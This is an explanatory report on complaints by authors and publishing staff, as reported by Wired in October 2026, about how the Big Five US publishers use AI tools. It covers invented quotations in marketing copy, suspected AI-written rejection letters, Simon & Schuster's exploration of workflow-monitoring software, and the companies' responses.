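# Authors' complaints about AI use at the Big Five publishers, as reported by Wired in October 2026

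## How is a book published, and where can AI tools enter the work?

On 28 October 2026, Wired published a feature in which bestselling authors, speaking anonymously, complained about how the largest American book publishers use AI. One said that marketing copy for a novel contained invented quotations, according to a summary published the same day in The A.V. Club's *Read This*. The complaints drew attention partly because publishers had spent much of the year handling accusations that authors were secretly writing with AI, and several of the same publishers were suing AI companies over copyright.

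The Big Five publishers are Penguin Random House, HarperCollins, Simon & Schuster, Hachette Book Group and Macmillan. All five are traditional publishers: they buy the rights to a book, pay the author, and edit, produce, market and distribute the book at their own cost. The German media group Bertelsmann owns Penguin Random House, which Cox (2026), in *Global 50 Publishing Ranking 2026 Announced*, described as the world's largest publisher of trade books (books for general readers). Rupert Murdoch's News Corp owns HarperCollins. The investment firm KKR bought Simon & Schuster from Paramount in 2023 (Fortune, 2023). Hachette Book Group is the American arm of the French publisher Hachette Livre, and Macmillan belongs to Holtzbrinck, another German group.

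KKR was able to buy Simon & Schuster because a judge had stopped Penguin Random House from buying it the year before. That antitrust case produced an unusually full public account of how the business works. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2022) draws on testimony from authors, agents and the chief executives of all five companies, and puts the Big Five's share of American trade book sales in 2021 at nearly 60 percent. The US Department of Justice's *United States’ Pre-Trial Brief* (2022) put their share at over 90 percent for the books publishers expect to sell best, counting those whose authors received at least $250,000 up front. A bestselling author who falls out with one of the five and wants similar money is therefore mostly choosing among the other four.

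### The tools

Most of the complaints concern large language models, which are AI systems that produce text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of it. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini all run on such models. A user can attach a document as long as a novel and get back a summary, a letter or a back-cover description within about a minute. The output may include hallucinations, meaning false or unsupported text that reads as fact, such as a line of dialogue that appears nowhere in the novel.

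The version of the tool determines what happens to the novel after someone uploads it. A consumer-facing AI tool is a chatbot open to the public, and its settings may allow the company to train future models on what users enter. Users can switch this off in all the common chatbots, according to the Authors Guild's *AI-Related Model Publishing Contract Clauses*, a set of contract wordings that the American writers' organisation recommends. An enterprise AI tool is a version that an organisation licenses, usually under a contract that limits what the AI company may store or train on. Bot Mutiny's *HarperCollins, Simon & Schuster and Hachette Staff Say Publishers Quietly Use AI* (2026), an account of a Wired feature from earlier the same month, quotes Simon & Schuster's head of communications as telling Wired that its staff have "a limited number of enterprise-level AI tools". An enterprise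 licence governs where the manuscript goes but does not in itself prevent hallucination, since the underlying model may be the same.

### From the agent's email to an offer

When a novelist has a literary agent, the agent sells the book to publishers and negotiates the contract. Publishers often buy non-fiction on the basis of a proposal, but novelists generally have to submit a full manuscript, so the publisher has the complete text from the first day. The agent sends it to selected editors at several imprints. An imprint is the brand name of one editorial group inside a publisher, and Penguin Random House alone has close to 100 in the United States. Agents tend to try the Big Five first, because those publishers can pay the most, and approach smaller houses if the response is weak.

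At the publisher, an editor or an assistant reads the manuscript and takes it further or turns it down. The author may see the rejection letter, if the agent passes it on, but not the internal notes behind it. An editor short of time could use a language model to summarise the novel, assess its prospects or write the rejection. Agents told Wired that they had begun to suspect editors of using AI to write rejections, and employees at three of the Big Five thought the agents were right, Bot Mutiny reported. Copyright law protects the manuscript at this stage, but the author has no contract with the publisher yet, so any promise about AI in a later contract does not cover this reading.

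An editor who wants the novel then decides how much to offer. The standard method is to prepare a projected profit-and-loss statement, which sets expected sales and list price against production and marketing costs. The sales estimate matters most, and it comes largely from "comps", earlier books that resemble this one in subject, literary merit or the author's background. Editors also consult their sales, marketing and publicity colleagues, and they will offer more than the projection supports for a book they badly want. In one auction described at the antitrust trial, opening bids ranged from $150,000 to $400,000, and Penguin Random House's Viking imprint won after six rounds with a bid of $775,000. More than half of books sell without an auction, through talks between the agent and a single editor or imprint.

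A language model could suggest comparable titles, gather market research or draft the memo that argues for the book. If it suggested poor comparisons and nobody noticed, the publisher's offer might be low. The author sees only the offer, not the calculations behind it, and would have no way of knowing why.

The offer consists mainly of an advance, which is money the publisher pays up front against the author's future royalties. Royalties are the author's share of sales. Their rates vary by format (for instance, 7.5 percent on paperbacks and 10 percent on the first 5,000 hardbacks), and publishers rarely change them. The publisher keeps the royalties until they have covered the advance. The book has then "earned out", and further royalties go to the author. Most books never earn out. Their authors still keep the advance, but for many it is all the money they will receive from the publisher.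 Publishers pay the advance slowly, in installments. In an example from the US Department of Justice, an author with a $400,000 advance receives four payments of $85,000 over several years, after the agent's usual 15 percent commission. The payments typically come on signing, on acceptance of the manuscript, on publication and a year after publication.

### Editing and copy-editing

Once both sides have signed, the author must deliver a finished text. The Authors Guild's *Model Trade Book Contract* has the author send the complete work as an electronic file by an agreed date, so anyone with the file could upload the whole book to a chatbot. The editor reads it closely and sends back notes on plot, character and pace, and the author revises, often more than once. Authors care a good deal about who edits their books. The journalist Charles Duhigg testified at the antitrust trial that his editor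 was "the reason I'm there" at Penguin Random House.

An editor could use a language model to summarize each chapter, look for plot holes, write the letter of notes or rewrite passages outright. These uses involve AI to very different degrees. The Authors Guild's model clause has the publisher promise not to use AI to "substantially edit" a manuscript, with an exception for basic spelling and grammar checkers. Authors see the results of editing and normally have a say over changes to their text. However, they cannot easily see how an editor arrived at a suggestion, and several of the complaints to Wired rest on inferences about this.

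Next, a copy editor, often a freelancer, corrects grammar and spelling and checks consistency, so that a character who has green eyes in chapter two still has them in chapter thirty. The author answers the copy editor's queries and later checks the typeset pages, called proofs. Software has helped with this work for decades, and a language model could also check timelines and names. Human editing can miss what AI makes up. Rosenbaum (2026), in *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm*, recounted how a non-fiction book whose author had used AI in the research went through five editorial rounds and more than 4,000 tracked changes and still contained 26 quotations that did not hold up.

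### The cover, the copy and the campaign

From this stage on, the work moves away from the author's own text, and the author has less control over it. In-house or freelance designers make the cover. A large publisher may go through many versions. Duhigg recalled 13 or 15 mock-ups for one book. The publisher normally chooses the cover it thinks will sell, though the Authors Alliance's *Spotlight on Book Publication Contracts* (2019) advises authors with strong preferences to negotiate a right of approval. This lets the author refuse a cover, whereas the more common right of consultation only obliges the publisher to ask for the author's opinion. A designer could use an image generator for rough ideas or for the finished art. The Authors Guild's recommended clause requires the author's consent for AI-generated covers but lets a human designer use AI as an aid, provided that the artwork remains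 substantially human.

Marketing copy is the text used to sell a book, including the back-cover description, the retailer's product page, advertisements and newsletters. Editors, marketing staff and copywriters write it, and publishers differ in whether they show it to the author. *Contracts in Publishing* (2024), a guide from WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, lists the book's description, along with its title and cover, as a subject for "consultation and approval". An author can reasonably expect to see the back cover before it goes to print, but may not see the many smaller pieces of copy, such as advertisements, until they are published.

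This is probably the easiest stage of publishing at which to use a language model, because the texts are short and familiar in form, and each book needs many of them. An employee could upload the novel and ask for a 150-word description, ten advertising lines and some striking quotations. Asking for quotations is risky because they could be invented, so someone has to check them against the book. The person checking may not have read the novel recently, or at all. The author could spot a false line at once but may never be sent the marketing text.

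Publicity is the work of winning unpaid coverage. Publicists write to reviewers, radio producers and television bookers, and their success depends heavily on relationships built over years. Trial witnesses named the *Today* show and National Public Radio among the sought-after outlets. Authors usually hear about the resulting interviews but seldom read the letters that led to them. A language model could write those letters, along with press releases and lists of likely reviewers. Employees at HarperCollins, Simon & Schuster and Hachette told Wired that AI was already producing marketing materials, publicity copy and routine communications, according to IBTimes UK's *Publishers Accused of Using AI Behind the Scenes as Authors Face Scrutiny* (2026).

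Sales teams persuade shops to stock the novel and display it prominently. Publishers also want it to appear high in online search results, and Penguin Random House hires data scientists to study how Amazon's search works. AI tools could write the notes that sales representatives carry into meetings, choose search keywords or forecast how many copies to print. Authors see hardly any of this work and learn how sales went mostly from their royalty statements. The quality of the work still matters to them, because sales, marketing and publicity are a large part of what a Big Five publisher offers beyond the advance.

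### Writing with AI, publishing with AI, and training AI

Public argument about AI and books often runs together disputes that involve different people and different rules.

One dispute arises when a publisher or reader suspects an author of using AI to write a book. Hachette cancelled the American release of Mia Ballard's horror novel *Shy Girl* in March 2026 after such allegations, according to the Greek newspaper To Vima. Ballard denied the allegations and said an acquaintance who edited the book had used AI. Accusers often rely on AI detectors, programs that estimate whether a language model wrote a text. The Authors Guild's *AI Best Practices for Publishers* (2026) warns that many authors now fear a false accusation.

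The October complaints are instead about publishers' staff using AI on books written by people, at any stage from submission to sale. All the incidents in the A.V. Club's summary of the feature involve the publishers' own work, although its description of publishers "forcing AI tools into the workflow" could suggest that authors have to write with AI.

AI developers have also used books as some of the text for training language models, often without permission. In training, a developer runs enormous quantities of text through a model and adjusts it until its predictions improve. Authors and publishers are largely on the same side in this dispute, against the AI companies. The Authors Guild (2026) called a settlement with Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, the largest copyright settlement in history, but said it came nowhere near repairing the harm.

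A single use of AI at a publisher can lead from one dispute into another. An assistant who pastes a manuscript into a consumer chatbot for a summary may also be supplying it as training data if nobody has changed the settings. An editor who accepts a model's rewritten paragraph puts AI-generated text into a novel whose author may have promised the publisher that it contains none. This is embarrassing and has legal consequences, because AI-generated text cannot be copyrighted. To Vima found that the copyright rule was one of the few firm rules the industry could enforce.

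## What did the authors tell Wired?

Adam Morgan's feature for Wired ran under a headline about Macmillan, whose staff described a party for a workplace AI assistant that the company later dropped. Morgan also spoke to bestselling authors, and this account of their comments comes from Olivia Singh's report in The A.V. Club. *Why do publishers struggle to make debuts a hit?* (Bransford, 2026), a freelance editor's weekly roundup of book news, added some details two days later. The two summaries agree on the main points, but both draw on the Wired article, so their agreement confirms only what Wired printed, not what happened at the publishers.

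### Quotations that were not in the novel

The most specific complaint came from an author who reported hallucinated quotes in a novel's marketing copy. Novelists know their own books and can search a manuscript for a line in seconds, so an author who reports that a quotation isn't there is probably right. The claim that a language model made up the quotation is an inference, unless someone at the publisher admitted it.

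The inference is reasonable, because language models are prone to inventing quotations, and Bot Mutiny reported that employees at three of the Big Five had already told Wired their companies used such models to write back-cover copy. But a human copywriter might also misquote a book by working from memory, trimming a line to fit the space or putting quotation marks around a slogan. Publishers also tend to start writing the copy before the text is final, so a line that seems invented may come from a draft the author has since revised.

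Checking the claim would require the marketing copy and every draft the publisher received. A quotation that matched an old draft word for word would be left over from that draft. A loose match would suggest careless paraphrase. If a quotation matched none of the drafts, a person or an AI tool invented it.

Showing that a model did so would take more evidence. The best evidence would be a log of an employee's prompts and the tool's replies, or an email in which the employee explained how they wrote the copy. A company can often retrieve logs from an enterprise AI tool, but probably not from an employee's personal account. An AI detector would not help much, because back-cover copy is short and detectors do worse on short texts. An employee might also have written the copy themselves and taken only the quotations from a chatbot.

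Bransford says the false quotations were in "jacket copy", which strictly means the text on a hardback's cover and flaps. If they were printed on the jacket, every buyer of the hardback may have received them, and correcting them would have meant printing new jackets. Correcting an online advertisement could have taken minutes. People in publishing also use "jacket copy" loosely for a book's description wherever it appears, so the two summaries may not conflict. Neither summary gives the number of quotations or makes clear whether the public saw them.

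### The publisher's reply

The author said the publisher "gaslit" them when they confronted it about the quotations. Strictly, gaslighting means manipulating someone into doubting their own memory or judgment, but many people now use the word for any denial or brush-off. The author took part in the exchange and can report what the publisher said, but they are inferring that the publisher meant to mislead them.

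The single word doesn't make clear what the publisher denied. The publisher may have insisted that the quotations were real, that nobody had used AI, or that the author was making too much of a small mistake. Insisting that the quotations were real would have been odd, since the author could search the novel for them. It seems more likely that the author and publisher disagreed about how the errors got there.

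Whoever told the author that AI wasn't involved may have been mistaken rather than dishonest. Authors generally take complaints to their editor, often through their agent, and the editor may not know how a colleague in marketing or a freelancer wrote the copy. The emails between author and publisher would show what the publisher said and how dismissive it was, but only the publisher's internal messages could show whether it knew at the time that the denial was false.

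### Copy and revisions that seemed machine-made

Other authors had "gotten the sense" that publishers were letting AI do their work, producing marketing language or revisions that did not entirely make sense. These authors saw the odd text and inferred that AI was the cause.

Bland or overexcited marketing language is weak evidence of AI use, because people wrote that way long before chatbots existed, and language models were trained on their writing. A note asking the author to shorten a scene that is not in the novel would be more suspicious, as would a revision that confused two characters throughout a chapter. But an editor working on several manuscripts at once could make such mistakes without AI.

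The same roundup by Bransford covered an essay by the critic Maris Kreizman on why publishers no longer make a concerted effort to turn first novels into hits. Kreizman blamed corporate consolidation and overstretched employees. Overwork could explain the authors' experience without any AI, since overworked people write worse notes, but it also gives them a reason to have a chatbot write the notes.

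With revisions, the file may contain clues. Word processors record a name and a time for each tracked change. Several hundred changes in the same minute would mean that an editor had not typed them one by one, and a whole paragraph replaced all at once would suggest that the new version was written elsewhere. Neither would prove that AI wrote it, because an editor may have drafted the paragraph in another document, and software that compares two versions of a manuscript can give every difference the same time. As with the marketing copy, the publisher's tool logs would be much better evidence.

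Authors have reason to be careful about inferring AI use from how writing sounds, because other people do the same to them. The Authors Guild warned that many already fear false accusations, and some have begun to change how they write to avoid sounding like AI, according to a Bloomberg article that Bransford summarized. An editor whose notes happen to read like a chatbot's could be falsely accused too.

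If the authors are right, the revisions matter more than the copy because the revisions concern the text of the novel. Authors can usually reject a senseless revision, so it is more likely to waste their time than to reach readers. It may also make them doubt that their editor has read the book, and a close reading is much of what they want from an editor.

### A worsening relationship

Several of the authors' remarks are opinions about what publishers' use of AI means for them. One wondered why authors should stay with traditional publishers that hand everything to a machine, when authors could do the same themselves. "Everything" is an exaggeration, since the incidents concern marketing copy and revisions, and publishers also pay advances and get books into shops. But the remark does explain why some authors are considering other ways to publish. Those authors know their own intentions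 best, but they may not leave, and it won't be clear whether they have until they publish their next books.

Bransford adds that authors were also unhappy because they could not get publishers to promise not to use AI. Unlike the other grievances in this group, this is a factual claim that should be fairly easy to document, because authors and agents usually request contract terms in writing and publishers reply by email or with a marked-up draft. The exact request matters, since a publisher might refuse to rule out AI altogether, partly because so much office software now includes it, but still accept the Authors Guild's narrower wording on editing. If it refused even the narrower wording, the author would have more cause to worry.

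Another bestselling author told Wired that publishers had always regarded authors as a nuisance and that "now there's a desire to make us obsolete". The author thought that publishers were also making themselves obsolete. The reported incidents do little to support the claim about publishers' motives. A publisher that uses a chatbot to write back-cover copy may be replacing a copywriter, but it still needs a novel to sell. Plans to commission AI-written fiction would be stronger evidence that publishers want to do without authors.

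The broader complaint that trust has suffered has independent support. In April, Hannah Bowman, a literary agent who chairs the AI committee of the Association of American Literary Agents, told Publishers Weekly (2026) that mistrust, including between publishers and authors, was the industry's greatest danger. She wanted every party to be open about how it uses AI, especially in creative work. Bowman was responding to Hachette's cancellation of *Shy Girl*, where suspicion of AI use fell on the author's side. Relations were therefore already strained for reasons other than publishers' own use of AI, and it is hard to tell how much of the damage that use has done.

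### What "forcing" means

The phrase "forcing AI tools into the workflow" comes from the subheading of The A.V. Club's report. In the text, Singh writes of publishers' "insistence on using AI". She also begins with romance authors who rely heavily on generative AI, then immediately says "the AI push" is driving some novelists away from publishers. This order adds to the impression that authors have to write with AI.

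Neither summary contains an example of a publisher making an author use AI. If publishers were doing this, authors would probably mention a contract term that required it, or an editor who told them to run a draft through a chatbot before submitting it.

The authors describe publishers using AI on their books without asking them. The invented quotations and odd revisions are examples, if the authors are right that AI caused them. According to Bot Mutiny, employees also told Wired that three of the Big Five had brought AI tools into their work without authors' consent. "Forcing" is a strong word for this, since nobody made the authors do anything, but it fits better when a publisher refuses an author's request not to use AI. The author's only sure way to refuse is then to take the book elsewhere, which may be impossible after signing a contract.

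The word fits some employees better. HarperCollins staff said that dozens of them were "voluntold" (told to volunteer) to become "AI Champions" and look for uses for the tools at monthly sessions. Workers at the three publishers also said that executives had often directed the use of AI. Still, having to suggest uses for a chatbot in a meeting is different from having to use one on a particular novel. Macmillan staff recalled being encouraged to use the company's assistant, and a vice president told Wired that leadership had issued no directives to use its successor, Google's Gemini, in the publishing process. Pressure on employees can affect authors indirectly, because an editor whose managers expect results from AI may try it on a manuscript even if neither the editor nor the author wanted to.

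### How much can anonymous testimony establish?

The authors spoke anonymously because they feared retaliation or other repercussions. Neither summary describes a publisher punishing anyone for complaining, but the fear is understandable. A publisher that has bought a novel still decides how much to spend on promoting it, and could punish the author by spending less. The author would find that very hard to prove, because publishers cut marketing budgets for many reasons. The publisher may also still owe the author part of the advance, and few rivals could match it.

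Anonymity also helps explain why the authors have not published their evidence. Anyone who saw the faulty marketing copy or a page of bad revisions could identify the novel, and therefore the author.

Morgan presumably knows who the authors are, as reporters usually do when they grant anonymity, and may have seen the copy and the emails. Neither summary mentions any documents, however, so readers have to rely on Wired's checking. Readers also cannot tell whether an author had another quarrel with the publisher, such as over poor sales. A publisher that does not know which novel is at issue cannot find out who wrote the copy, so it cannot apologize or show that the author is mistaken.

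Outsiders can check much more once they know the book's title. For example, anyone with a copy of *The Future of Truth* can try to trace the faulty quotations that Rosenbaum wrote about. In that case, though, the author used the AI, so the book is not evidence about AI use by publishers' staff.

An author's name matters less when they are only giving an opinion. One author complained to Wired that publishers take settlements from AI companies and then embrace AI, "feeding at both sides of the trough". Readers can judge that complaint from public facts without knowing who made it. Kreizman had pointed out the same contradiction on the record two weeks earlier, in Literary Hub's *Why Are Publishers Suing Big Tech With One Hand and Embracing AI* (2026).

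A handful of interviews cannot show how common these experiences are among the thousands of books the Big Five publish each year. Only one author reported invented quotations. If that account is true, it establishes that this happened once. The summaries do not give the number of authors Morgan spoke to, and some of the anonymous remarks may come from the same person. Authors with a grievance are more likely to talk to a reporter than authors who are content, which would make the problem look more common than it is. But some false quotations probably go unnoticed in copy that authors never see.

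The Authors Guild might be able to find out more, because it reviews contracts for its members and intervenes in their disputes. It could compare complaints about different publishers and report the pattern without naming authors or books. Its guidance for publishers, which it last updated on 13 October, two weeks before the feature, deals instead with AI detectors and authors who do not disclose their own use of AI.

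## What do publishers' employees and the companies themselves say?

Employees can describe what happens before authors see the edited page or finished copy, such as which software the company buys, what managers want staff to do with it, and who objects. Wired ran two features in October 2026 that drew on employees' accounts. For the first, it interviewed more than two dozen workers at HarperCollins, Simon & Schuster and Hachette, who spoke anonymously to protect their jobs. That feature was out by 10 October, when the podcast Daily Tech Headlines covered it in the episode *Book Publishing Staff Report AI Is Being Used Covertly*. The second, on 28 October, added employees from Macmillan and Penguin Random House.

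The fullest summary of the first feature comes from Bot Mutiny, a little-known website. *AI: Publishing's 'Voluntold' AI Revolt* (Parekh, 2026), from a technology newsletter, gives the same details about software licences, staff contests and company replies. *Pri knjigah vedno več umetne inteligence*, a short report in the Slovenian computer magazine Monitor, also covers the rejection letters, the layoffs and a staff protest at Simon & Schuster. All three appear to rely on Wired's interviews, so the other two support the accuracy of Bot Mutiny's summary but add no new first-hand accounts.

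If Wired spread its interviews evenly, it spoke to about eight or nine people at each of the three companies. Publicists and editors may know little about each other's work. Friedman (2026), a journalist who covers publishing, noted in *Writers' AI Fears Often Run Ahead of the Facts* that large corporations do not always know what their thousands of employees are doing. An employee who reports AI use and a spokesperson who denies it may therefore both be sincere.

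### HarperCollins

A current employee told Wired that senior leaders at HarperCollins had bought licences for Claude months earlier but "very quickly realized they didn't know how to implement them". Staff said the company had also bought licences for ChatGPT and Jasper, a marketing platform. HarperCollins pressed both junior and senior people into volunteering as "AI Champions".

Executives apparently wanted the company to use AI before they knew which tasks it would do well. Jasper, a marketing platform, is a partial exception because its purpose is obvious. Its purchase is the closest link between a company's spending and the authors' complaints about marketing copy. The purchase can't be linked to the invented quotations, though, because nobody has publicly named the publisher of that novel.

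At one of the Champions' sessions in the spring of 2026, some employees raised legal, ethical and environmental objections to AI. The person leading the meeting dismissed these as "the cost of doing business", according to an attendee. Bot Mutiny does not identify the speaker, but the remark would matter more coming from a senior executive than from a colleague running the session.

HarperCollins's lawyers seem to have been more cautious. According to one source, the legal team turned down several editors who wanted to put whole manuscripts into an "open-loop" AI tool. The term seems to mean a tool that sends text outside the company's control, and Parekh paraphrases it as a public chatbot. The refusal may reassure authors, but only one source described it, and it would not stop an editor who never asked. It is also unclear whether editors may put manuscripts into the company's licensed version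 of Claude. Editors who want to enter a whole novel probably plan to use AI for more than writing emails.

HarperCollins did not respond to Wired's requests for comment. Companies stay silent for many reasons, so this does not confirm the employees' account. However, the company could easily deny the claims about licences if they were false, and its contracts with suppliers would show whether the claims are true.

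### Simon & Schuster

Simon & Schuster gave the most detailed answers of the five companies, and they confirm part of what its employees said.

Staff told Wired that in May 2024 the company held a contest for the best uses of AI, with a $10,000 prize. Entry-level pay at the Big Five in New York averaged less than $48,000 in 2023, according to Parekh, so the prize was worth more than a fifth of a junior employee's annual salary. Employees also described a workshop with OpenAI representatives some months before the feature, where the recommended uses for ChatGPT included writing emails to literary agents.

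One employee said the company had since "rolled back some of the AI-pushing" because staff kept complaining at company-wide meetings. This is fairly credible, since someone who only wanted to make the company look bad would have had little reason to mention it.

Wibke Grutjen, the company's global chief marketing and communications officer, told Wired that employees "across all functions" could use a small set of enterprise tools but did not have to, and that the company prohibited any AI tool it had not vetted and approved. This does not contradict the staff, since a company can offer a prize for using AI without making it compulsory. "All functions" presumably includes editorial, so Grutjen in effect confirmed that editors have access to AI. The reply does not cover what editors may do with the approved tools, including whether they may use them to write to agents, or whether anyone tells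 the author.

The more serious dispute concerned software from Skan AI. In the weeks before the first feature, word spread among employees that Simon & Schuster was running a trial of it "at the apparent urging of KKR", the investment firm that owns the publisher. Investment firms generally try to raise the profits of the companies they buy, so KKR would have had a motive to look for savings. But "apparent" suggests that employees could not show Wired any instruction from KKR, and Bot Mutiny includes no comment from the firm.

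Employees began collecting signatures on an open letter to the chief executive, Greg Greeley. It expressed "strong opposition" to Skan AI and asked the company to commit to keeping it and similar software out of its work. Greeley was still fairly new. Simon & Schuster (2026) announced the appointment on 9 March, describing Greeley as a veteran media and technology executive. In Canadian Press' *Simon & Schuster names former Amazon executive Greg Greeley as CEO* (2026), a spokesman confirmed that this was the first time in memory that the company had hired a chief executive from outside. Some employees may have expected a former Amazon executive to champion automation. But the company was interested in AI before Greeley arrived, since the prize contest took place almost two years earlier.

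Greeley answered in a memo to employees on 6 October, before the Wired feature appeared. Greeley wrote that the company had been exploring a Skan AI product called Blueprint, but that "no decision has been made" to use it or any other tool to monitor productivity or analyze workflow. Greeley also claimed not to have seen the materials on this "early-stage exploration" before hearing employees' concerns the previous day.

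The memo confirms that employees were right about the company's interest in the software, but not whether there was a trial. A trial of Blueprint on employees' computers would already have collected data about their work, whereas an exploration might have involved only a sales presentation and some documents. In their letter, employees had asked for a promise that the company would not adopt such software, but Greeley told them only that it had not yet decided.

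The memo appears to be the company's latest public statement on Skan AI. Since then, no outlet seems to have reported how many employees signed the letter or whether Simon & Schuster adopted or dropped Blueprint.

### What workflow software records, and why staff feared it

*As workplace surveillance grows, experts say it's good to know the ways* (Bussewitz, 2026), an Associated Press report, describes monitoring tools that track employees' locations, measure how quickly they complete tasks, and access the cameras on their work phones and laptops. Thousands of employers use these tools, many of which spread during the coronavirus pandemic.

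Workflow-analysis software is a narrower category. Typically, a program on each employee's computer records which applications they open, what they click on and how long each step takes. Some also record typing or take screenshots. The software then combines the records of many people who do the same job and works out the usual sequence of steps. Managers can see where work gets held up and which steps are easiest to automate because people repeat them in much the same way every time.

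For example, a publicist sending out advance copies of a novel might open a list of reviewers, copy a name into a standard letter, change the title, send the letter and note the date in a spreadsheet. After tracking a dozen publicists for a month, the software could estimate how many hours this task takes and mark it as suitable for an AI tool. It would collect much less information about a phone call in which a publicist persuades a television booker to take an unknown novelist.

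According to Bot Mutiny, many Simon & Schuster workers objected to the surveillance and to Skan AI's "automation discovery" tools, which they feared the company would use to shadow and then replace them. The accounts of the Wired feature do not list exactly what Blueprint records, but a record detailed enough to map a task can also show who does it slowly, so the two worries are hard to separate. Greeley's memo grouped Blueprint with productivity-monitoring and workflow-analysis tools.

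Wilneida Negrón, of the labour nonprofit Coworker, told Bussewitz that AI lets employers build "dossiers" they can use to punish workers or try to predict their behaviour. Researchers at three American universities found that some of the most common monitoring programs had passed workers' names, email addresses and other personal data to hundreds of outside companies without clearly disclosing it. Both points are reasons for employees to ask what a product collects and where the data goes, though neither is evidence about Skan AI in particular.

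The answer also matters to authors, because an editor's screen shows unpublished novels, notes on them and emails from agents. A program that took screenshots could copy parts of a manuscript even if the editor never entered any of it into a chatbot.

The fear of replacement had a recent precedent at Meta, the owner of Facebook. Citing Reuters, Parekh wrote that in April 2026 Meta began recording its American employees' mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes, and taking occasional screenshots, to train AI agents to do computer work. Meta was planning to cut 10 percent of its workforce at the time, and its chief technology officer wanted agents to do most of the work while people directed and reviewed them. More than 1,600 employees signed a petition against the program in May. In June a security lapse exposed some of the recordings inside the company, and Meta paused the program indefinitely.

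Simon & Schuster's position differs from that of Meta, which develops AI and was using the recordings to train it. A publisher with a map of its workflow would still have to find software that could do the tasks, and much publishing work depends on taste and personal relationships. Software could more easily take over parts of several jobs than a whole job. If AI did half of what four publicists do, the company might keep two of them.

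In June 2025 a group of authors wrote to the Big Five and other American publishers, asking them not to replace staff "wholly or partially" with AI tools and to hire only human audiobook narrators. More than 1,100 people signed the accompanying petition in less than 24 hours, Michigan Public (2025) reported, and the novelists Jodi Picoult and Paul Tremblay were among those who signed after the letter's release. AI may replace outside contractors sooner than staff. Monitor noted that the first book translations made entirely with AI were already appearing.

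### Hachette and the rejection letters

Hachette told Wired that it supported AI "for operational purposes, when they help our authors' books reach more readers", but not for creative uses. Its spokesperson counted "communicating with our authors and partners" as a creative use.

Hachette explicitly classes an email to an agent as creative, though most people would probably call it routine office work. A back-cover description, which most people would probably call creative writing, could well count as operational because its purpose is to help a book reach readers. If so, Hachette's policy would permit the kind of AI-written copy that authors complained about to Wired. The company could clear this up by publishing a list of the tasks it regards as operational.

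The statement is much clearer about rejection letters. A rejection letter is a communication with a literary agent, one of a publisher's most important partners, so an editor at Hachette who had AI write the letter would be going against the company's stated position.

According to Parekh, the agents who began to suspect editors of this earlier in 2026 had compared rejection letters from the same editors and seen telltale signs of AI writing. Comparing letters is better than judging one by its style, because an agent who has dealt with an editor for years knows how that editor writes. If an editor who used to send two blunt sentences starts sending three smooth paragraphs of praise and regret, the agent has reason to wonder whether AI wrote them. But a new assistant might have written the letters, or the editor might have adopted a template.

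Employees at Hachette, HarperCollins and Simon & Schuster backed the agents' suspicions, but Bot Mutiny does not make clear whether they had watched colleagues use AI tools or merely knew that the tools were available. Their accounts are more persuasive if they had watched it happen. The claim is easiest to believe of Simon & Schuster, because staff there described a workshop that recommended using ChatGPT for emails to agents.

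At Hachette, the employees' belief and the company's statement can both be true. Editors may be ignoring the policy or unaware of it, or Hachette may have settled on its position after some of the letters went out. Its spokesperson told Wired that the company did not "support" such uses, which is weaker wording than Simon & Schuster's ban on unapproved tools. A written rule with an effective date would show whether and when Hachette forbade editors to do this.

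The harm to the author depends on how much the AI did. If an editor read the novel, decided against it and had a chatbot turn three rough notes into a courteous letter, the author has lost little. If the chatbot also read the novel and supplied the reasons, the author never received the editor's judgment, though the letter would look much the same. Agents use those reasons to decide whether the author should revise the book and which editor to try next, so invented ones could mislead them.

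Emma Dries, an agent who used to work in editorial at HarperCollins and Penguin Random House, told Wired that publishers need "to be clear about what is being used and when", a simpler request than a ban. Hachette's distinction partly meets that request, but agents still cannot tell whether AI helped to write a particular letter.

### Macmillan

Macmillan employees described a welcome party that the company held in 2024 for NOA, a new AI chatbot. The company encouraged them to use it to write emails, set goals for their performance reviews, do market research and brainstorm, according to The A.V. Club. One employee found it unhelpful and counterproductive. Macmillan has since been trying to bring in Gemini instead.

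The story is embarrassing, but it is weak evidence of harm to authors. Setting goals for a performance review doesn't affect their novels. Market research is more likely to affect them, because an editor might use it when deciding how much to offer for a book. The complaint about NOA's quality also concerns a tool from 2024, and AI systems have improved a great deal since then. An employee who found NOA useless might find Gemini good enough to rely on, so how staff use it and whether they check the results would matter more.

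Kelly Collins, Macmillan's vice president of communications and community, denied that there was any directive to use Gemini in the publishing process, and specifically in evaluating submission letters, which agents use to introduce a book to an editor. A spokesperson would be unlikely to mention such a specific task unprompted, so Wired may have asked about a claim that staff were using Gemini for it.

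Collins was denying that executives had ordered anyone to use Gemini. That leaves open the possibility that executives encouraged it, as employees said they did with NOA, or that an editor chose to use it independently. To reassure authors, a company could say that it forbids staff to evaluate submissions with AI, or explain how they may do so. Collins's reply, as The A.V. Club reported it, does neither. The denial is still useful evidence that Macmillan's leaders don't require editors to use AI on books, because an employee with an email containing such an instruction could easily disprove it.

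### Penguin Random House

The A.V. Club listed Penguin Random House among the companies whose employees told Wired they were wary of AI tools, but its summary contains no specific incident there and no reply from the company. This does not mean that Penguin Random House uses less AI than its rivals, since the first feature concentrated on three other publishers and reporters can describe only the companies whose employees agree to talk to them.

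Friedman reported in September 2026 that Penguin Random House was on record as using AI detection software, and guessed that many other publishers were doing the same without disclosing it. In November, *Early Drafts and Process Notes Prove Little to Nothing* (Friedman, 2026) described an author whose agent had dropped her after a British publisher ran her manuscript through Pangram, the leading detector. The publisher was reportedly Cornerstone, part of Penguin Random House's British business.

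If that report is right, staff in at least one part of the group have run a manuscript through an AI detector before making an offer for it. A detector only estimates whether text is AI-generated, so its use reveals little about how employees do the rest of their work, such as writing letters or marketing copy. Friedman believes that every major publisher uses AI in its normal business operations, even if editors and designers keep it out of the creative process. That would include Penguin Random House, but it is less clear there than at Simon & Schuster which tools staff have and for which tasks.

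### Fewer people, more books

Some employees told Wired they were reluctantly experimenting with AI because layoffs had left them with too much work. One described large teams reduced to five or six people and said "we're doing double or triple the number of books". Monitor reported that editors and publicists saw the new tools as an attempt to make up for the lack of staff.

A copywriter whose workload doubles might have one day for each book instead of two. The copywriter may feel forced to use an AI tool, though it saves no time if someone then has to read the whole novel to check the result. An overworked employee is therefore more likely to use the tool and less likely to catch its mistakes. This could explain how false quotations get into marketing copy without anyone intending to deceive the author.

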